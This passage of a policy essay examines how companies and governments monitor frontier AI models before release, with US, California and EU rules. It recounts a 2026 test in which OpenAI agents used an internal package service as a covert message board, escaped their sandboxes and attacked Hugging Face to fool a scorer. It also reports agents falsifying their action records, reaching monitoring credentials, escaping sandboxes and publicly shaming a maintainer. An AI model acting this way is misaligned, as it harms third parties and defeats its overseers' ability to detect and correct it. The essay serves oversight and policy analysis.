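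Sheahan's method uses past conversations, so it finds problems in models that people are already using. Researchers can't simply add it to a deployment simulation, because no user is there to react to the simulated reply. But it can add to the list of behaviours to check in the next model. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do. That behaviour is one of the 20 that Williams and colleagues track.

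Near-miss reports could serve the same purpose before as much harm is done. The OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) shows how a public monitor might classify them. It labels the research an "AI hazard", meaning something that has caused no harm but plausibly could. To apply that label, someone has to imagine the harm that might have followed. An engineer who finds that an agent has switched off a monitoring tool may restart the tool and tell nobody if they don't see why the shutdown matters.

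Companies could lower this barrier by asking staff to report anything that surprised them, even if they can't explain why it is dangerous. But voluntary reports have their own bias. Ziosi and colleagues note that incident databases may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones. The databases also can't include a kind of event that has never happened.

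### Searching public sources

Outsiders can look for misbehaviour without a company's help. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share. They collected posts that mentioned AI, included a screenshot or a shared chat, and contained either a word related to scheming or an expression of shock, surprise or fear. Searching for these reactions makes the method more open-ended, because people can be alarmed by something they have no name for.

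One AI model discarded about 95% of the 3.39 million posts, and another scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In the highest-scoring incident, volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of software rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent then published a blog post shaming the person responsible.

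Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject doesn't explain the whole rise. Growing use of AI agents might explain more of it, because neither figure measures how many people were using them. The scoring also involves judgement. The scoring model agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but 516 of the 698 incidents received the lowest score that counted.

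This search relied on terms, definitions and a scoring guide that the researchers wrote with scheming in mind, though they added a separate score for "unknown unknowns" so that the model could flag oddities that didn't fit. The method still finds only what users notice and choose to post.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) want to use public sources to detect loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. They start from two specific threat models, drawing on 14 expert interviews. In one, an agent escapes from its developer and gathers money and computing power. In the other, an institution gives an agent real authority, and the agent gradually goes beyond its role. The paper lists 12 traces such systems might leave, from unusual network traffic to shifts in an institution's purchasing records.

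Some of these traces are general enough to reveal behavior that neither threat model describes. The interviewees especially trusted signs that an agent was doing far more than its task required or using great skill for a trivial purpose. The lead they trusted most was traffic to the few cloud providers that run frontier models, but those providers can see it far better than the public can. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and they have no confirmed case to test their list on.

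Most public evidence appears after release, with occasional exceptions. In March 2026, weeks before the official announcement, outsiders learned of Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos Preview and the company's internal assessment of its risks because Anthropic had left the material in an unsecured data store. Researchers who rely on public sources may benefit from similar mistakes again, but governments can't base a monitoring system on them.

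### Harms that arise between systems

All of these searches look for something an AI system does wrong. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that some of the worst harms may come from how systems interact. A complex system has many parts whose combined behaviour is hard to predict, even for someone who understands each part. For example, a power cut can bring down the internet connections that help run the grid, causing more power cuts.

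AI could produce similar cascades. Many products rely on the same few models, so a small flaw in one model can appear at once in every product that uses it. Feedback loops could also cause cascades. If an AI system predicts house prices and sellers follow its predictions, it changes the prices that it will learn from next.

Kolt and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for defining systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, which they think largely ignores unpredictable cascades. They have a point, although it is hard to see how a law could require a company to foresee such cascades. More usefully, they suggest examining how closely AI systems are connected to one another and to critical infrastructure. If 60% of a country's hospitals used the same model to order drugs, a regulator would have reason to worry even without knowing what fault might occur.

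Measuring connections requires less foresight than listing harms, but somebody must still decide which connections to record. A map of the hospitals' software might not show that their suppliers use the same model. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, goes further and recommends simulating how companies, users and regulators would respond to one another before a new rule takes effect. Such a simulation can show consequences that its builders didn't expect, but only consequences of what they included. If they left out the suppliers, they would not discover a shortage that began with them.

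The complexity argument is more useful for showing that lists of harms will be incomplete than for identifying the missing harms. Regulators can use it to work out where a failure would spread, which helps them decide where to put safeguards and whom to ask for reports, but developers can't use it to predict whether their next model will cause a failure.

### How much do searchers still need to know?

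An open search offers some chance of recognising a problem that nobody has named. Sheahan's judges found faults that nobody had described to them, and the OpenAI audit would probably have caught calculator hacking. Monitoring therefore doesn't strictly depend on "knowing what to observe", if that means naming every harm in advance.

Searchers need more general knowledge to choose where to look and to judge what counts as wrong. They won't find a fault by searching ChatGPT conversations if it leaves no trace there. An auditor can object to a fake web search without having heard of calculator hacking, because it already has a rule against deceiving users. It would have much more trouble with a harm that broke no existing rule.

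Once a search finds a new problem, somebody has to name and define it. Williams and colleagues could not estimate the rate of calculator hacking until they had defined it and written instructions for a grader, and a company can't set a threshold for a behaviour it hasn't defined. Open search therefore adds to the list of things to monitor, and developers should do it before every major release. It works best on faults that are fairly common and visible in a single exchange. Somebody still has to anticipate very rare catastrophic acts, or ones that need a tool no model has had yet.

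## What needs watching inside a company before a model is released?

Even a thorough search just before release comes too late if the model has already done harm during training or testing. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, raised this problem in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which compares AI with cars, toys and medical devices. Those products mainly endanger their users, so it makes sense to test them just before they go on sale. A powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, and can do so before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

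### Harm before release

One danger is that someone could steal the model's weights. If a thief took them a month before release in the hospital example, the safeguards the company added by launch day would not protect anyone from the thief. METR points out that the risk of theft makes training harder to undo than deployment. A company can end the danger from selling a model or using it internally by stopping that use, but someone could still steal the weights as long as they exist.

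Employees could also misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons while only they have access to it. METR adds that society probably doesn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI.

The model could also do harm on its own. An AI agent with unintended goals might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR warned that this could happen even during training.

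A capability test shows how much damage a thief, an employee or the model could do, but not whether any of them is doing it, so a company also has to watch for each. Theft might show up in records of who opened the weights and how much data left the company. Misuse by staff might show up in logs of their requests, if they can't edit the logs. To catch a model acting on its own, the company needs to monitor the model's reasoning and actions wherever it has tools, including in training and tests.

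METR recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to secure their model weights before building more powerful models, monitor internal use, publish how they make decisions about risk, and protect whistleblowers. METR still thought testing before release would probably be necessary. It acknowledged that openness can increase the risk of theft, because thieves are less likely to look for a model they haven't heard of.

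In early 2025, eighteen months before there was a real case to examine, METR argued mainly by analogy. It pointed out that governments require strict security for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology long before anyone uses them.

### Testing during training

Some evaluators now want outsiders to test models during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He expects a smart model with bad goals to do harm during training or internal tests.

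Starting earlier would also give testers more time. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, agreed that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help. (A sandbox is an isolated computer on which a model can act without affecting anything else.) But Chan doubted that they would solve the underlying problem, which is that people find it hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than they are. A company may learn from an early test that it needs a better box, but it still has to work out how to build one. Testing may even add to the danger, because testers have to give the model tools and a task to see what it does with them.

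### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked another company during a safety-related test run by OpenAI. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve data as proof. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

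To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Both choices make sense for that purpose, but they also made the test more dangerous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to break into other systems, as seen in this test, can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

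OpenAI relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no contact with the others. But all of them could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents began using it as a message board, and some exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

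According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, about 1,200 agents used the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were running the research model. OpenAI's technical report says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

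The trouble began with tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also check a record of their work and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check that record, so the answers they already had would have passed.

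OpenAI's first announcement, in July, said that the models had been trying to get the test solutions. Whether agents are trying to steal answers or deceive the scorer affects what a company should watch. A company that expects theft will guard the answers, while one that expects deception will also look for agents that study the scorer or tamper with the records of their own work.

### What OpenAI noticed

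OpenAI's staff and tools picked up signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI's two August accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn what this meant |
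| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the internal network, and responders traced this to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of the package service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
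| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere | The two companies compared evidence and found the connection |

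The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but on 5 July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still didn't appreciate its existence or importance. OpenAI therefore had the observation it needed, but it hadn't reached the people who could have acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

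OpenAI also had the wrong threat model. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack primarily as a security issue, and only later recognised that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it. The response on 5 July fits that first understanding. Staff blocked the flaw they knew about, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. These repairs didn't change the agents' tendency to look for ways onto the internet, and by 8 July they had found another one and started a new board.

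OpenAI had told these agents to hack, so a report of hacking was roughly what staff expected, which may have made the June warning easier to dismiss. Staff needed an indicator of activity beyond the assigned target, such as contact with any machine that was not part of the agent's task.

OpenAI discovered its role in the attack partly by luck. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems, which the technical report treats as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, this alert would not have happened. OpenAI then needed evidence from Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. By then nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. A smaller company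 might not have noticed the break-in, and OpenAI would have had nobody to compare evidence with.

### What OpenAI was not watching

OpenAI was monitoring its network, its accounts and whether its services were running. It also had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought. These monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests.

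The missing evidence was unusually clear. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it wanted a solution. Another called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and refused to join. METR found that agents generally recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but testing a monitor on a known incident overstates how well it would detect a new one. OpenAI acknowledges that it used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Too many false alarms might also lead staff to treat every alert as they treated the one in June.

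The monitors also depend on agents not hiding their reasoning. These agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to alter their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, or about 7%, contained falsified actions. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Axios reports that on 19 July agents were able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Developers therefore need to keep records that the monitored model can't reach, and to watch for attempts to reach them.

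Earlier signs had appeared during training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken. They were sometimes rewarded for this, which would have encouraged more of it. Agents had also contacted one another without permission. The overall rate of this contact stayed roughly constant during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

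Suppose a company counts 100 unauthorised messages in the first week of training and 100 in the last, but the number that share data rises from 2 to 20. The total would show no change, so the company would need to define the serious cases and track them separately, as OpenAI did afterwards.

A simpler indicator, which requires no access to the agents' thoughts, is whether any model has ever solved a task. OpenAI could have used its past results to list the tasks that no model had solved, and limited how long agents worked on them. According to its technical report, agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. A limit would have lost some information about the models' maximum ability, but 198 tasks with no known solution were providing little of that.

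OpenAI has since begun requiring chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and tests that involve both tool use and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It now also calls staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The second change may matter more. On 27 June the alert was real, and staff let the test continue. Under the new rule, staff pause after a real alert of the highest severity unless they have a reason to continue. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, which would allow a pause about an hour after the activity surfaces. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of machines. A pause after an hour would have been soon enough then, but it may not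 be with faster agents.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### What the outside investigators could establish

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, with some overlap, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The second set was much better evidence because the first could have left out agents that used the board without leaving the expected signs of an attack.

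METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators caught several errors and expect that they missed others. They also can't rule out that the model misled them, although they saw no specific case of it lying.

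OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and it agreed with METR on seven questions. These asked what the agents did and why, but not how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, or how well the company responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions was removed. The investigation therefore gives good independent evidence about the agents but almost none about the people supervising them. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and the company says it is still reviewing its processes.

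OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt that the company gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR only outlines the prompt, in which OpenAI told each agent to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents were therefore not following an instruction to attack Hugging Face.

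According to The Decoder, METR had already said that investigators in a full investigation should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR received most of the relevant transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth, but it couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test whether the model would do the same thing again or something worse.

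### Assessing a company instead of a model

An investigation after an incident can only explain what went wrong. Earlier in 2026, METR tried assessing companies before anything serious happened. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.

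METR assessed the companies as a whole because the risk a model poses inside a company depends on whether it can reach important systems and whether somebody checks its work. METR also intends to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for each release, so it would cover internal models that developers don't plan to sell, such as the research model in the Hugging Face attack.

In the report, METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It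 expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. According to The Decoder, the report also documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, they escaped from a sandbox or hid evidence of what they had done.

The July attack supports much of this assessment. Hundreds of agents pursued a project that nobody had authorised, partly on another company's machines, and went unnoticed for days. It is an imperfect example of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI staff had started the agents as part of a test, and the agents weren't hard to remove once OpenAI understood what was happening. OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July.

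METR acknowledges that any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the release of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined, read METR's private report on it and withdrawn, readers would not know. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it thought the information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

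METR also depends on good relations with the companies it assesses. It tried not to invite comparisons between them, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Chan told Axios that testers in general have to stay on good terms with companies because the companies give them access voluntarily. But the four companies had no right to approve METR's final publication. They received a draft a week in advance, and METR made only minor changes in response.

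These conditions make the report more reliable as evidence of danger than of safety. Four companies allowed METR to publish that their agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, even though they had an interest in looking careful. If the report doesn't mention a problem, there may have been none, or a company may have had it removed from the report. Future assessors would therefore need a rule, agreed in advance, on what companies may withhold and when readers must be told that a company has withdrawn.

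### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He also supported embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). By November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

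The November essay also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which each model helps build a better one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters's observation that Amodei proposes writing a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days into law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate for slowing a dangerous race. The wait also gives people time to examine a model before the company comes to depend on it.

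Two weeks is long enough for a great deal of automated testing, because a company can run many tests at once. Anthropic could measure the model's hacking and biology skills, check whether it deceives its users, and plant sabotage to see whether its monitors detect it. It could also replay old research sessions with the new model, as OpenAI did with coding sessions. Replays would be particularly useful because the company wouldn't be using the model for capabilities research during the wait, so nobody could observe how it behaves in that work or how much of the work it automates. Embedded evaluators could meanwhile read the raw results instead of a summary.

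A 14-day wait may be too short for a study of how much a model helps people with a difficult task. It would also give Anthropic only two weekly readings of any rate, which is too few if rates vary from week to week as much as OpenAI's did. Serious problems can also take a long time to understand. At OpenAI, twelve days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the company's discovery that they had attacked Hugging Face. METR then made three visits over 18 days, mostly to study a single week of activity. A problem that began on the first day of the wait could easily remain unexplained at the end.

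The 14-day wait also starts only after training, and it restricts only the model's use in capabilities research. OpenAI's agents left their first request for help on the package service on 12 May, during a training run, and the attack took place during a test. The wait would not have prevented either. Anthropic would get more from it by monitoring training and testing just as closely, and by deciding beforehand which findings would keep the model out of capabilities research after day 14.

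## What do laws and agreements let governments see, and how is it checked?

Anthropic chose its 14-day wait and can shorten or drop it without asking anyone. Governments that want a more dependable view of unreleased models can either persuade companies to share information or pass laws that require it. The US federal government relies on agreements, while California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws. The agreements give the government more access in one respect, because federal testers can use the model itself before release, while California's law mostly produces documents.

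### Federal testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests models from companies that have agreed to let it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, bringing the total to five companies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models.

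Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Its staff can also work in classified settings, where they may know of attack methods that a company's own testers don't. These advantages should make CAISI's results better evidence about misuse than most company tests, but outsiders can't confirm this. CRS's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the research service of the US Congress, points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out other frontier developers. Meta was outside the system, and in June 2026 the White House was still urging it to submit its models, as Hale (2026) reports in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*.

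President Trump added a second voluntary scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, and a model that does is a "covered frontier model".
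3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order says that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or permit. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, notes that the White House originally proposed a 90-day window. The 30-day maximum is longer than many outside testers now get, but the window can be shorter, and a company may have used the model internally for weeks before it opens.

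The scheme also covers only the danger of hacking. A model that was poor at hacking would never become a covered frontier model, even if it could help someone design a pathogen or tended to sabotage its developer's research. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, if the developer had signed one.

### A framework that few people have read

The White House completed the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to release the framework, partly because smaller and open-source developers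 had mostly been left out of the preview.

The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether a participating company could still share its models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on companies giving it access.

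It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model on them, and the questions might teach attackers something. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. A small company that can't read the procedure doesn't know when to come forward, what it would have to hand over, or how the government would protect it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. It adds that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although they get early access to the most capable models. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, with the government keeping the final decision. These centres already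 have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing partners.

This would be a limited improvement. The centres would work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking. They would also assess only how well the benchmark measures hacking, so somebody else would have to ask whether other things are worth measuring too.

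It is unclear how voluntary the scheme is. CRS warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. But CRS also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking capabilities, and Conner calls the new arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A company that has seen a competitor forced to suspend access to a model may not feel free to refuse. If so, the government will see more models than it would under a truly voluntary scheme, but under terms that neither Congress nor the public can examine.

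### What California requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Lawfare, it would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows much of that advice.

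The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving work from the main training run to later stages. It doesn't include the operations a model performs when it answers.

Most of the duties fall on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

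- publish a safety framework and comply with it, covering matters such as capability thresholds, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use
- publish a report on each new frontier model, at or before its release, that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose
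- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, and alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but their release reports need only include basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and release date. A laboratory with billions in investment but few customers could therefore train a very powerful model and have to tell the public almost nothing about its dangers.

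A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model, so California may learn nothing about a particular model's test results beforehand. The main exception is the summaries on internal use, which are valuable because they cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. But these summaries are only quarterly. At OpenAI, 69 days passed between the agents' first message on 12 May and the discovery on 20 July that they had attacked Hugging Face, and that whole period could fall between two summaries. Even a summary sent during that period would have contained only what its writers knew, and OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what their own staff had seen.

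The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would not qualify, even if it harmed many people, because it would have harmed them in separate incidents.

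The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower still. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has happened, but it covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control only if someone is hurt. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and doesn't occur in a test designed to bring it out.

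This wording leaves room for reasonable doubt about whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Agents did falsify records of their work, and the exclusion might not apply because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that small, obvious falsifications did not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. A company could even more easily decide that it need not report a near miss.

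The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, except claims made reasonably and in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe their reasons and keep the full text for five years, so a later investigator can ask for it.

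New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A shorter deadline brings officials in while they can still help, but the company will know less about what happened when it reports.

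### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act does more than California's law to give a government early notice. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. According to the Act's preamble, companies can know this before they finish training because they allocate computing power in advance. The 50,000-chip cluster described earlier would cross the threshold after six days. A company planning a 90-day run on it would know this in advance, so its notice could be due before training began.

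Officials learn from the notice that a large model is coming, but little about what it will be able to do. So that they can find out more, the Act requires developers to keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

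A Code of Practice fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before they release it, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. As GovAI notes, the code also commits them to describing how they intend the model to behave. Officials can compare this description with the list of tests a company ran.

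The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through a programming interface or its source code, appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies when a test goes wrong before release. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. On one reading, this leaves an internal hacking test outside the Act, even if the agents escape and attack someone.

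The exemption in the same article does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape fits that category badly, even though Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI intended to try out a model on Hugging Face. The other argument for applying the Act is that developers of the riskiest models must manage risks throughout a model's life, which would mean little if the duty began only at release. That argument is stronger for a model on its way to market than for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to sell.

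The exemption makes sense for ordinary research, which would suffer if every experiment needed paperwork, but much less sense for tests that give a highly capable model hacking tools and turn off its safeguards. If courts accept the broad reading, the EU will have strong powers over models once they are on sale but few before then, when the Hugging Face attack happened. Legislators could avoid this by keeping the exemption but requiring a report whenever a test affects a computer outside the developer's control.

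### Why Britain has refused to make testing compulsory

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before releasing them. Metreweli compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine, and wanted it to cover models whose weights anyone can download. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. According to The Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds fears that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to technology it needs, including for its own defence, because American and Chinese companies develop most frontier models.

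The fear has some basis, as researchers at GovAI found in 2026 that companies have sometimes released new models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. But Britain has had these delays without a compulsory testing law, so at least some of them must have other causes. A company would also lose more by withholding a model from Britain if other countries required the same test. Reynolds's argument is therefore stronger against a test that only Britain requires than against one it shares with the EU or several US states.

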